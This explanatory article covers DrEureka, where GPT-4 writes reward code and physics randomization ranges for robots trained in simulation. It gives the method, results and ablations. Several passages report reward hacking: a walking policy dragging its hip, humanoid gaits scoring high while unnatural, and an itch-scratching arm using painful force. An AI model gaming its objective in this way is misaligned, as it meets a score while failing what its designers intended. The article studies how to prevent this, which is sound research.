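# DrEureka: using a language model to write rewards and simulator settings for real robots

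## Training robots in simulation, and what Eureka had automated

DrEureka is a method for training robots in which a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, does two jobs that engineers usually do by hand. It writes the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training, and it chooses how widely the simulator's physics should vary so that the learned behaviour still works on a real machine. Yecheng Jason Ma and William Liang of the University of Pennsylvania were equal first authors, working with colleagues at Penn, the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin. The work appeared between May and July 2024, first as a preprint and then at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Delft. As its main result, *DrEureka* (2024) reports that controllers trained with the language model's choices made a real four-legged robot walk 34% faster and 20% farther across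 several surfaces than controllers trained with settings written by robotics researchers.

### Policies and rewards

The robot in that result is a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped with 12 motorised joints. It is controlled by a policy, a trained controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The inputs are the positions and speeds of the joints, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and a history of earlier readings and commands. The output is a target position for every joint, which a simpler controller converts into torque. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, put the usual rate for walking controllers at roughly 50 to 200 updates a second. The policies are small neural networks, with fewer than 10 million parameters.

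In reinforcement learning, a robot's policy is learned by trial and error instead of being written as rules. The robot tries actions, receives a score for each moment of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. DrEureka used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most work on legged robots. The score comes from the reward function, which is code that people have traditionally written.

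Engineers usually reward a walking robot for much more than moving at the right speed. The human-written reward for the Go1 has twelve terms. Three reward the robot for matching a forward speed, matching a turning rate and keeping its feet in the air between steps. The other nine are penalties for such things as collisions, a tilted body, joints near their limits and jerky commands. The weights range from 0.6, on errors in body height, down to five billionths, on joint acceleration, partly because the raw quantities differ so much in size. Someone has to choose all of these numbers. A robot that barely moves can outscore one that walks if the penalties are too heavy, and if they are too light, the robot may thrash forward in a way no real motor would survive.

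There is no formula for the right balance, so engineers write a reward, train a policy, watch what the robot does and edit the reward. Serena Booth and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in 2023, and 92% reported designing rewards by this trial and error, while 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DrEureka's predecessor, cites these figures. It also notes that a reward that works under one set of training settings may do badly under another, which limits how much an engineer can reuse from earlier projects.

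### Why the training happens in a simulator

All this trial and error would wreck a real robot. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running on hardware. The robot would wear out and fall over, and a person would have to stand by to pick it up. Their review covers two-legged robots, but builders of quadrupeds use simulation for the same reasons.

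A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot's body moves when its motors push and its feet meet the ground. DrEureka used Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a quadruped project, a single consumer graphics card ran 4,096 simulated environments at once. According to Frey and colleagues, training a policy entirely in simulation had become a widely used way to make a legged robot walk by 2026.

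*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes the gap to differences in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design, and a walking robot encounters most of these within a few steps. Simulated motors often deliver exactly the torque the policy commands, but real motors lag and have limits, so a policy trained on ideal motors tends to push too hard or at the wrong time. Simulated ground is usually rigid and flat, whereas carpet and grass give way, and friction changes with moisture and wear. The simulator can also supply exact joint speeds and body positions, which the real robot has to estimate from noisy, slightly delayed sensor readings. Small errors matter because balance depends on when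 each foot lands and how hard.

### Randomizing the physics

One way to reduce the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot is to measure the robot and correct the simulator to match, which is called system identification. This requires data from the physical machine and a lot of labour, and some mismatch always remains. With domain randomization, the engineer instead accepts that the simulator will be wrong and varies physical parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength during training, so that the policy has to walk under many slightly different conditions. If the ranges include the real-world values, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

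Someone still has to decide which parameters to vary and within what limits. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* is a current example of setting these ranges by hand. During training, it varied foot friction, foot bounciness, body mass, and starting joint positions and velocities by 5% to 20% of their initial values, and applied random shoves to the robot's body.

The limits chosen for a simulator setting such as friction affect what the policy learns. If the simulated floor is always about as grippy as dry rubber, the policy may learn a gait that depends on that grip and slips on polished tile. If the floor instead ranges from ice to something close to glue, a single policy must cope with all of it because the robot has no friction sensor, and the safest gait may be a cautious shuffle that suits no floor especially well. Bao and colleagues describe both problems: narrow ranges can miss real-world conditions,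 and overly broad ones can make the control problem intractable or produce over-cautious or unstable policies. Even when randomization succeeds, the policy settles on an average solution that is not tailored to the robot it will run on.

Bao and colleagues call the choice of ranges a "poorly scaled, heuristic-driven process". The choice is harder still because suitable ranges can depend on the reward. A gait learned under one reward may work on slippery floors where a gait learned under another fails, so an engineer who changes the reward may have to revisit the ranges as well. DrEureka was meant to remove the work of going back and forth between the two.

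### The design problem

Ma and colleagues state the engineer's job as a single optimisation:

$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M,\mathcal{T},R)\big)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $M$ is the simulator. It consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, and a rule for how each action changes the state.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is a distribution over such rules, in other words the randomized physics. Choosing it means choosing which parameters to vary and the randomization ranges.
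- $R$ is the reward function.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, here PPO. Given the simulator, the randomized physics and the reward, it returns a policy.
- $M^*$ is the real world.
- $F$ is the task score, a measure that takes a finished policy and returns a number for how well it does the job. The subscript says where the policy runs while it earns that number.

Read from the inside out, the expression describes training a policy in simulation with some choice of $\mathcal{T}$ and $R$, running it on the real robot, and recording its task score. The goal is to find the pair that maximizes this score. This is difficult because everything inside the brackets happens in simulation, while the score comes from real-world runs, which the designer cannot use during training.

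The reward $R$ has to provide guidance during training that the task score $F$ lacks. For the walking task, $F$ in simulation is the sum of $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$ over every time step, where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second. A robot moving at exactly 2 m/s scores 1 per step, one moving at 1.5 m/s scores about 0.37, and one standing still scores almost nothing. This is a reasonable way to rank finished policies, but a robot that has just learned to creep forward scores hardly better than one lying on its side, and the formula doesn't penalize a gait that would burn out the motors.

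Ordinarily a human engineer picks $\mathcal{T}$ and $R$. DrEureka instead gives GPT-4 a plain-language description of the task and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 writes both as executable code. Searching over every possible pair would take far too much computation, so the method chooses the reward first, then uses the resulting policy to help set the ranges. People still provide the task score, the simulator and the learning algorithm.

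### Eureka

Eureka, released in October 2023 by a team from NVIDIA, Caltech and the universities of Pennsylvania and Texas, had already automated the reward half of this. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions, tested them by training policies in simulation, and had the model revise the best ones. Ma and Liang were its first and second authors. In the notation above, Eureka solves the easier problem in which $M^*$ and $M$ are the same, because the policy only has to perform in the simulator where it was trained.

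The team tried Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 required a pair of simulated human-like hands to do things like open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. The team compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these expert-written rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

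The 83% is 24 of 29 tasks. In the paper's fuller account, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, so some of the "wins" may be ties. The 52% is based on each reward's gain over training on the bare task score, relative to the human reward's gain. The team limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit keeps a few very high values from inflating the mean (a Eureka reward scored nearly 12 on opening a cabinet), but the lower limit also reduces the effect of any outright failures.

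The training settings favoured the human rewards, because earlier researchers had tuned the settings for those rewards. But Eureka's search selected rewards by the same task score used in the comparison, so its success is mainly evidence that GPT-4 can raise a score people have already written down. That score may not capture what people want. The team asked 20 people to compare videos of two simulated humanoids running, one trained with Eureka's best reward and the other with a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second, although it ran a little slower.

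Eureka was tested almost entirely in simulation, where its best-known demonstration was a hand that spun a pen through its fingers. The one exception was a preliminary experiment in which a real robot hopped. When the DrEureka team later trained a walking policy with plain Eureka and loaded it onto a real Go1, the robot did not walk at all.

### The three test tasks

DrEureka's tests used physical robots that each cost less than $10,000. Each robot already had an Isaac Gym simulator and training code that other researchers had shown to work in the real world.

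For the main test, Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to walk along a 5-metre laboratory track at a target speed of 2 m/s. The robot can go faster, but they judged this speed a fair compromise between difficulty and safety. They measured forward speed and the distance covered along the track, so the maximum distance was 5 metres. GPT-4 produced 16 sets of randomization ranges. The team trained policies on each set with three random seeds, and reported results for the best set and the average.

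The human-designed baseline used the reward and randomization ranges that Gabriel Margolis and colleagues had written for fast quadruped running. All policies used the same learning settings, so only the reward and the randomization were meant to differ. However, the baseline policy learned to follow a range of commanded speeds, which rose gradually during training, and the team then tested it only at 2 m/s. DrEureka's policies trained for that speed from the start, so some of their 34% advantage could come from training for a single speed. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the exact ranking and used the comparison to check that the method could produce a useful design.

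The second task used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers, a thumb and 16 joints. The hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible without dropping it. The policy received the hand's current and past joint angles but no information about where the cube was. The team again had a human-designed baseline, and measured total rotation in radians and the time before the cube fell.

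In the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball, and it was scored by how many seconds it stayed on. No earlier reward or set of ranges existed for this task, so there was no human design to compare against. Isaac Gym could not accurately simulate a soft, bouncy ball, so the robot trained on a rigid one.

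## How the language model writes the reward function

DrEureka finds its reward function by running Eureka's search with one addition to the prompt, a safety instruction to produce steady, smooth and feasible motion. Ma and colleagues also give GPT-4 the task description and the simulator's source code, which names the quantities a reward can use, such as the torso's height or the limits of each joint. In a general message, the same for every task, they tell GPT-4 to act as a reward engineer and show it the format the function must have.

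### The search loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes several reward functions from the same prompt. DrEureka kept Eureka's settings of 16 functions per round and five rounds.
2. PPO trains a separate policy on each function, with the simulator's physics at its default values.
3. The task score ranks the policies, and the search keeps the function that produced the best one.
4. The search adds that function to the prompt along with its task score and training statistics, and GPT-4 uses them to write the next batch. This is reward reflection.

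At the end, the search returns the best function from any round and the policy trained on it.

The training statistics show how the task score, the episode length and each term of the reward changed during training. The prompt also includes advice on how to interpret them. If the task score stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes, the learning algorithm can't optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it. Li and colleagues note that removing reward reflection cut the average normalised score by 28.6% in Eureka's tests on the Isaac Gym tasks.

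The search runs entirely in simulation, so it keeps any reward that raises the simulated task score. Ma and colleagues expected this to favour rewards without safety terms, since a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. They put the safety instruction in the prompt so that GPT-4 could balance safety against speed while writing the function. If penalties were added to the finished reward by hand, an engineer would have to choose them and balance them against the other terms.

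### The final walking reward

GPT-4's final reward for the walking task multiplies five terms:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot J\cdot e^{-0.1d}$$

Here $v$ is forward speed in metres per second and $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. The orientation error $g$ is 0 when the body is level and grows as it tilts. $J$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the size of the change from one action to the next. The table shows the calculation for one time step of a fairly good walk.

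| Term | State of the robot | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.8 m/s | 0.82 |
| Height | 2 cm off target | 0.90 |
| Orientation | error of 0.05, a tilt of about 3° | 0.78 |
| Joint limits | all joints within limits | 1 |
| Smoothness | action change of 1 | 0.90 |
| **Product** | | **0.52** |

A perfect step would earn 1. If any joint goes past its limit, the reward for that step is 0.

The human-written reward adds up its twelve terms, so a robot can make up for bad posture with good speed. With the errors in the table, it gives about 0.017 for speed and subtracts less than 0.001 in total for height, orientation and action change. In GPT-4's product, the same three errors remove 36% of the reward. A product of these terms also can't go below zero, whereas a sum with heavy penalties can, in which case a robot may do better by falling over early to end the episode. But the product is 0 whether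 a joint is slightly or far out of range, so it doesn't guide the robot back into range.

The speed term provides the guidance that the task score lacks, since a robot moving at 0.5 m/s gets 0.22 from it and a robot standing still gets 0.14. In simulation, the team trained policies with GPT-4's reward and with the human-written one, using the human-designed randomization ranges for both. Policies trained with GPT-4's reward learned faster and performed better in the end. Those trained with the human-written reward made little progress when the team fixed the target speed at 2 m/s, and did comparably well only with the original curriculum of rising speeds. The human-written speed term is as steep as the task score, which probably explains the difference.

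Much of GPT-4's reward came from the prompt. Ma and colleagues had asked for a speed of exactly 2.0 m/s, a torso height near 0.34 m, an upright body, smooth movement and joints within their limits, and each request became one term. GPT-4 chose the formula and steepness of each term and multiplied the terms together.

### A revision on the yoga ball

Ma and colleagues also published one reward revision for the yoga-ball task. GPT-4's first reward gave the robot 1 point whenever its torso was at least two ball radii above the ground. It added a bonus for keeping the feet close to the top of the ball and a small penalty for abrupt changes in action. The task score, which is the number of time steps the robot stays on the ball, averaged 115.5 over the training run.

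Given these statistics, GPT-4 made the smoothness penalty five times heavier and doubled the weight of the height term. It also put the height term in an exponential, with the explanation that this would make the reward gradient smoother. In the next training run, the task score averaged 407.7.

The explanation does not account for the gain. Above the threshold, the new height term is $2e^{(z-2r)/10}$, where $z$ is the height of the torso and $r$ the radius of the ball, both in metres. The torso of a standing Go1 is roughly 0.3 m above the top of the ball, so the exponential is $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03, and even at 0.5 m it would be only 1.05. The term is therefore almost flat above the threshold, and it still drops to 0 below it. This is consistent with the training log, where the height term averaged 1.95 per time step, close to what a constant 2 would give.

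In practice, GPT-4 had changed two weights. The heavier smoothness penalty seems to have affected the robot's behaviour. Dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the episode length shows that the average change in action fell by about 40%. This may be why the robot stayed on the ball longer, but with only one training run for each reward, the difference could also be luck.

The final yoga-ball reward still had nearly flat exponentials for height and foot position, and comments in the code described their settings as "fine-tuned". The reward amounts to a roughly fixed bonus for every step on the ball, minus penalties for large or jerky actions. GPT-4 may have used exponentials because the standing advice in its prompt suggested them.

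### Testing the safety instruction

To test the effect of the safety instruction, Ma and colleagues repeated the walking search with only the target speed in the task description. They trained the policies for this comparison without domain randomization, so that only the rewards differed.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
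| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

The policy trained without the instruction is the plain Eureka policy that did not walk on the real Go1. In simulation it had learned to move with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on the written objective without doing what the objective's author intended. GPT-4's reward included two safety penalties, for abrupt actions and body rotation, but they were not enough to prevent dragging. The reward had no terms for torso height, orientation or joint limits.

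The task score measures only forward speed, so it did not reveal the problem either. The dragging gait scored higher, and a search choosing between these two rewards by task score would have kept the one that produced it. The safety instruction prevented this by changing which rewards GPT-4 wrote. Even with the instruction, the policy was almost 30% slower on the real robot than in simulation.

### What people supplied

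People had to know what a safe gait looks like to write the instruction. For each task, Ma and colleagues wrote the task score, set targets and named the kinds of motion to avoid.

| Task | Task score, summed over time steps | Targets in the prompt | Motion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | closeness to 2 m/s | speed of 2.0 m/s, torso height of 0.34 m, level body | abrupt actions, joints at their limits |
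| Cube rotation | rotation speed, capped at 0.25 radians per second | rotation at about 0.25 radians per second | cube sliding or falling, fingers straying from their starting position |
| Yoga ball | 1 for every step on the ball | torso at least two ball radii high | unsafe or infeasible actions, jittery or fast actions that could burn out the motors |

Some of the instructions to GPT-4 came from experience with the simulators. The team asked for slow cube rotation because the hand simulator sometimes produced extreme readings of rotation speed. For the yoga ball, they told GPT-4 to keep its penalty weights small and to use a weight near 0.00001 for any penalty on torque. A neural network calculated the torques in that simulator, so their size was not visible in the code. The final reward did not use torque.

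### Later versions of the loop

By 2026 researchers had published many variations on Eureka, often with a more elaborate search. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Eureka can lose a good design after one bad round, because each round builds only on the best reward from the round before. Its method keeps a pool of the five best rewards and uses separate prompts to explore new designs, refine the best one and combine good ones. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges past rewards in a tree and uses a search algorithm to decide which branch to extend. Chang and colleagues compared the methods on six Isaac Gym tasks, with scores scaled so that the human-written rewards score 1. Eureka averaged 1.46, RF-Agent 2.15 and R2E 2.49. Both newer methods still rely on a task score provided by people to select rewards.

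A broader comparison found much smaller differences. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one framework. The researchers re-ran six of them, including Eureka and RF-Agent, on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. One of the six, REvolve, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other five methods was consistently better than another.

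The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- summarising the feedback to the language model;
- using task success to select rewards;
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

Supplying the environment's source code and giving feedback on each reward term, both central to Eureka, showed no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with Eureka's results, where performance fell 28.6% without that feedback, called reward reflection. One possible reason is that GPT-4 needed the extra information and Claude Opus 5 does not, but the researchers did not test different models.

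They also found diminishing returns from extra rounds, and suggest that later rounds mostly adjust the reward's weights, as happened on the yoga ball. With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about as well on seven of ten tasks when the language model wrote them all at once as when it wrote them over several rounds. More rounds helped with the other three tasks, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

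Most of these methods depend on a task score, so the BIRD researchers also built ERA-U, which never uses the benchmark score during its search. Instead, Claude Opus 5 looks at 20 frames from a video of each policy and rates how well the robot completed the task. ERA-U came second of eight methods overall, although its lead over REvolve is uncertain. ERA-S, which came first, is the same method except that it uses the benchmark's own measures to select rewards. The researchers used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose ERA-U's design, but it still came second when they left those tasks out.

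Claude's ratings were least reliable for the best policies. On high-scoring videos, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. A search that relies on such ratings may therefore fail to distinguish good policies from very good ones.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A policy can score well on a benchmark and still behave badly. The BIRD researchers watched 67 policies for walking and crawling on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the human-written reward that comes with the benchmark, but two of the researchers rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place earned similar rewards, so the reference reward was at fault, not just the training. This reward multiplies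 terms for posture, speed and smooth control, as GPT-4's reward for the Go1 does, so multiplying such terms does not by itself ensure a natural gait.

In another simulated task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Li and colleagues describe milder cases from other projects, including a reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it.

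Another approach is to have the language model write explicit requirements, which people can inspect before training. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 write rules in a formal logic, such as one requiring the body's tilt to stay below some limit throughout a short period. The models left the numbers blank, and the team filled them in from recordings of expert policies. The team then dropped any rule that the experts broke more than half the time and turned the rest into a reward for a simulated quadruped.

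When the team prescribed a gait for each range of speeds, the robot trained on Qwen's rules never fell and matched the commanded speed in every test from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, though it did not use several of the prescribed gaits at lower speeds. A policy trained on reward code written directly by GPT-5.5 failed every test at 1.9 m/s and above. When the team prescribed no gait, the robot trained on GPT-5.5's rules matched every commanded speed, but at 0.3 m/s it moved its legs rapidly and bounced. The rules covered speed and safety but did not describe how a slow walk should look.

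Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, went further by testing a Eureka-style search in which GPT-6 Astra wrote the rewards, built the evaluator and chose among the trained policies, with no human-written task score. In a study with 57 people, the search's policies averaged 2.10 out of 5 for carrying out the task and moving well. Policies that imitated a reference motion generated by GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.60, and the team's full method, RoboForge, which revises both the motion and the reward based on observations of the robot, averaged 3.97. The Eureka-style search had no reference motions and tried only two rewards in each of two rounds, so the evaluator may have contributed little to its low rating.

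## How the simulator's physics settings are chosen

The policy from the reward search was trained without domain randomization and reached only 1.21 m/s on the real Go1. The second half of DrEureka keeps the reward, sets the randomization ranges, and trains new policies using that reward and those ranges.

One difficulty in choosing ranges is that the right scale isn't obvious. A simulator accepts any positive number for joint friction, and the setting's name doesn't indicate whether 0.01 or 10 is sensible. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the values at which the first policy still works and give GPT-4 the results as limits. They call these limits a reward-aware physics prior because the limits depend on the gait that the reward produced.

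### Measuring the physics prior

The procedure is the same for every physical parameter:

1. Choose a set of values to try, at several orders of magnitude.
2. Set the parameter to one of these values and leave all the others at their defaults.
3. Run the first policy in the altered simulator, without further training, and check whether it meets a preset success criterion.
4. Repeat for the remaining values, and record the lowest and highest that passed.

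This takes little computation, because the policy only has to run, and the tests can run in parallel.

The walking task had 13 parameters. Their search ranges came from four general templates: 0 to 10 for quantities that can't be negative, 0 to 1 for bounciness, -10 to 10 for offsets, and 0 to 2 for multipliers such as motor strength. The table shows five of the parameters, from their search ranges to one of GPT-4's final choices.

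| Parameter | Search range | Physics prior | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | [0, 10] | [0, 10] | [0.5, 5] |
| Added mass (kg) | [-10, 10] | [-5, 5] | [-2, 2] |
| Gravity offset (m/s²) | [-10, 10] | [-1, 1] | [-0.2, 0.2] |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | [-10, 10] | [-0.1, 0.1] | [-0.05, 0.05] |
| Joint friction | [0, 10] | [0, 0.01] | [0, 0.005] |

The prior cut the range for joint friction by a factor of 1,000, but it did not narrow the range for ground friction, so it gave GPT-4 no help with a parameter that matters a great deal for walking. The ground friction range has a lower limit of 0, which is strange because no robot can walk on a frictionless floor. Perhaps the setting applies only to the robot, and the simulator combines it with the floor's own friction.

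The procedure can also miss failures in two ways. It keeps only the lowest and highest values that work, so a value between them could fail and still end up inside the range. And it changes one parameter at a time, so it misses interactions. The first policy could walk with 5 kg of extra mass or with its motors at half strength, but nobody tested the two together, and that combination might be impossible on a 12 kg robot. Training on the full prior would include such cases, which is one reason to choose narrower ranges.

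### GPT-4's choice of ranges

GPT-4 receives the parameter names, their limits and a description of the task. Ma and colleagues tell it that its ranges need not cover most of the prior, and that more randomization makes the task harder to learn with a fixed amount of computing. They ask it to decide which parameters are useful, set a range for each and explain its reasons in code comments.

GPT-4 writes all 16 sets of ranges, or configurations, with no feedback between them, and each set stays fixed throughout training. Because each policy trains under different physics settings, simulation scores can't rank the policies fairly, so the team tested all 16 configurations on the real robot.

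In the published walking example, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the bounciness range because the task was "not focusing on bouncing". It described the gravity offsets as a stand-in for minor slopes. A sideways pull of 0.2 m/s² corresponds to a slope of only about 1°.

Many of GPT-4's numbers are just the prior's limits halved, although Ma and colleagues see these explanations as signs of physical knowledge. GPT-4 halved the limits for five of the 13 walking parameters and for the motor offset in the yoga-ball task, where the prior ran from -0.01 to 0.1 and GPT-4 chose -0.005 to 0.05. It probably copied that lopsided shape from the prior, since there is no obvious reason for a real motor's offset to range ten times further in one direction than in the other.

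The friction range of 0.5 to 5 is also hard to justify. GPT-4 said it would cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt, but it leaves out slippery floors and includes far more grip than ordinary ground provides. Rubber on dry concrete, for example, has a friction coefficient of around 1. GPT-4 could have dropped parameters it considered unimportant, but in the three published examples, one for each task, it randomized every parameter on the list.

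### Tests with other ranges

Ma and colleagues tested how much the ranges mattered by keeping GPT-4's walking reward and replacing only the ranges. The table gives the results on the real robot, with standard deviations for speed.

| Source of the ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m, maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the prior, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| Full prior | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
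| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| Random sampling within the prior | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 with no prior | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 with an uninformative prior | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 needed the prior. Without it, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors. The team counted all 15 as 0 m/s, so the average of 0.09 m/s implies that the remaining policy walked at about 1.4 m/s.

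The uninformative prior, which gave GPT-4 the original search ranges as limits, did no better. Those limits allowed the centre of mass to shift by 10 metres on a robot less than a metre long.

The advantage over the full prior is less certain because the speeds varied widely. Policies trained on the full prior did use more hip torque on the real robot, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the wide friction range led them to push too hard.

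DrEureka treats this ablation as a stand-in for methods that seek the widest ranges a policy can handle, such as the automatic domain randomization that OpenAI used to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The stand-in is imperfect because OpenAI's method starts with a fixed value and widens the range as the policy improves, whereas the ablation takes its limits from a policy trained without randomization.

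Random sampling did worse than the full prior, possibly because a random range can miss real conditions. A friction range of 6 to 9, for instance, would not include the friction of any ordinary floor. GPT-4 clearly did better than chance, but the team did not test a simple rule, such as halving every range around its default value, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from knowledge of physics.

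The result for the human-designed ranges is also hard to interpret. The robot was slower when trained with these ranges, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that ranges should suit the reward. Earlier researchers had chosen the ranges for a different reward, but the ranges also lacked four joint parameters that the DrEureka team had added. Either difference could explain the lower speed.

### Comparison with iterative optimisers

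Ma and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with two standard optimisation methods that use results from tests on the real robot. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples several configurations, trains and tests a policy on each, then samples new ones near the best performers. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next configuration. Each method was allowed 16 configurations, the same number as DrEureka.

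The physics prior was useful even without a language model. When the searches started from the prior, CEM's policy reached 1.46 m/s and Bayesian optimisation's reached 1.28 m/s. Without the prior, CEM started with a variance of 1 for every parameter, which is very large for joint friction and too small for some other settings, and it produced a policy that did not walk.

DrEureka took 3 hours, compared with 10 for CEM and 20 for Bayesian optimisation. Most of the difference is probably because DrEureka trained all its policies at once, while CEM needed four rounds and Bayesian optimisation needed nine. Sixteen trials are very few for a numerical search over 13 parameters, so the optimisers might have matched DrEureka's performance with more. But that would have meant testing more unproven policies on the robot, which Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid for safety reasons.

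### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

The human-designed walking ranges were in public code, so GPT-4 might have seen them during its training. Ma and colleagues argue that it had not memorised them, because if it had, it could have produced reasonable ranges without the prior.

Another possible explanation for the failure is that GPT-4 lacked information about the simulator's units. The prompt without a prior listed 13 parameter names but explained the numbers for only three. The four joint parameters were new, so the earlier code contained no ranges for GPT-4 to reproduce. It could have reproduced good values for friction and added mass and still ruined the training with a joint friction of 0.5, 50 times the highest value the first policy tolerated. The experiment therefore can't rule out leakage for the other nine parameters. Comparing GPT-4's unaided ranges for those nine with the human-designed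 ones would be a more direct test.

### What people put into the ranges

People chose the list of parameters from the simulator's documentation and removed some that had no effect in simulation. They also set the search ranges and the success criterion. For walking, the general templates required little knowledge of the robot, and most of the narrowing came from the prior.

In the cube task, by contrast, people had already set specific search ranges, such as a cube mass between 0.01 and 1 kg and a centre of mass within 1 cm of the default. For at least six of the ten parameters, including hand friction, joint stiffness and the cube's mass, GPT-4 received limits identical to these ranges. If the tests ran as described, the first policy passed at both ends of each matching range, so the prior added nothing to the useful limits people had set for these parameters.

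Ma and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the real cube weighed 0.046 kg. GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kg, citing that measurement. The prior alone would have allowed a cube more than 20 times as heavy as the real one.

For the yoga ball, the researchers warned GPT-4 that the simulated ball, unlike the real one, was rigid. GPT-4 repeated this in its comments and chose a fairly high range for the ball's bounciness, 0.4 to 0.9. But a rigid ball does not dent under a robot's foot, however bouncy it is, and no setting on the list could make it dent. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents the successor to Isaac Gym. The new simulator's physics engine supports soft bodies and inflatable objects, so engineers can now try to model such a ball directly.

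### From physics settings to whole environments

Later in 2024, several members of the DrEureka team extended the idea from physics settings to terrain. In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe physics randomization as a "restricted class of environment design", since it only involves picking ranges from a list. Their method, Eurekaverse, has GPT-4o write obstacle courses as code. Each program defines the height of the ground at every point and eight goals for a Go1 to reach in order.

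Eurekaverse runs for five rounds. In each round, eight policies train on different sets of courses, and the method usually selects the one that does best across all the courses generated so far. GPT-4o then receives the courses that trained this policy and statistics on how it performed, and writes variations of those courses. A full run took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost around $15 in GPT-4o fees.

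On 20 simulated test courses, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on human-designed courses. A real Go1 running this policy jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes over 50 cm high. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o keep making the courses harder without feedback on the policy's results, performance improved at first and then declined. DrEureka gives GPT-4 no comparable feedback when it chooses the ranges. Eurekaverse still relied on people for the reward, an example course and checks for impossible terrain.

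### Using data from the real world

Another way to improve on GPT-4's guesses is to compare the simulator with reality. *DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to rate how closely simulated pictures of a robot hand matched real photographs. An optimiser then adjusted the simulator's settings to raise the ratings while keeping some variety.

Across six manipulation tasks, their system succeeded in 78.2% of real trials, compared with 65.1% for a version of DrEureka, but it also included touch sensing and a curriculum of progressively harder skills. Its success rate fell to 65.8% when ordinary randomization replaced the image-based method, and to 67.1% when random numbers replaced GPT-4V's ratings. The ratings evidently helped, though a still picture reveals much more about lighting and texture than about friction or mass.

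Other researchers adapt the policy to the robot's actual conditions instead of using fixed ranges. Frey and colleagues describe controllers that continuously estimate physical parameters as the robot moves, to adjust to the ground or a load.

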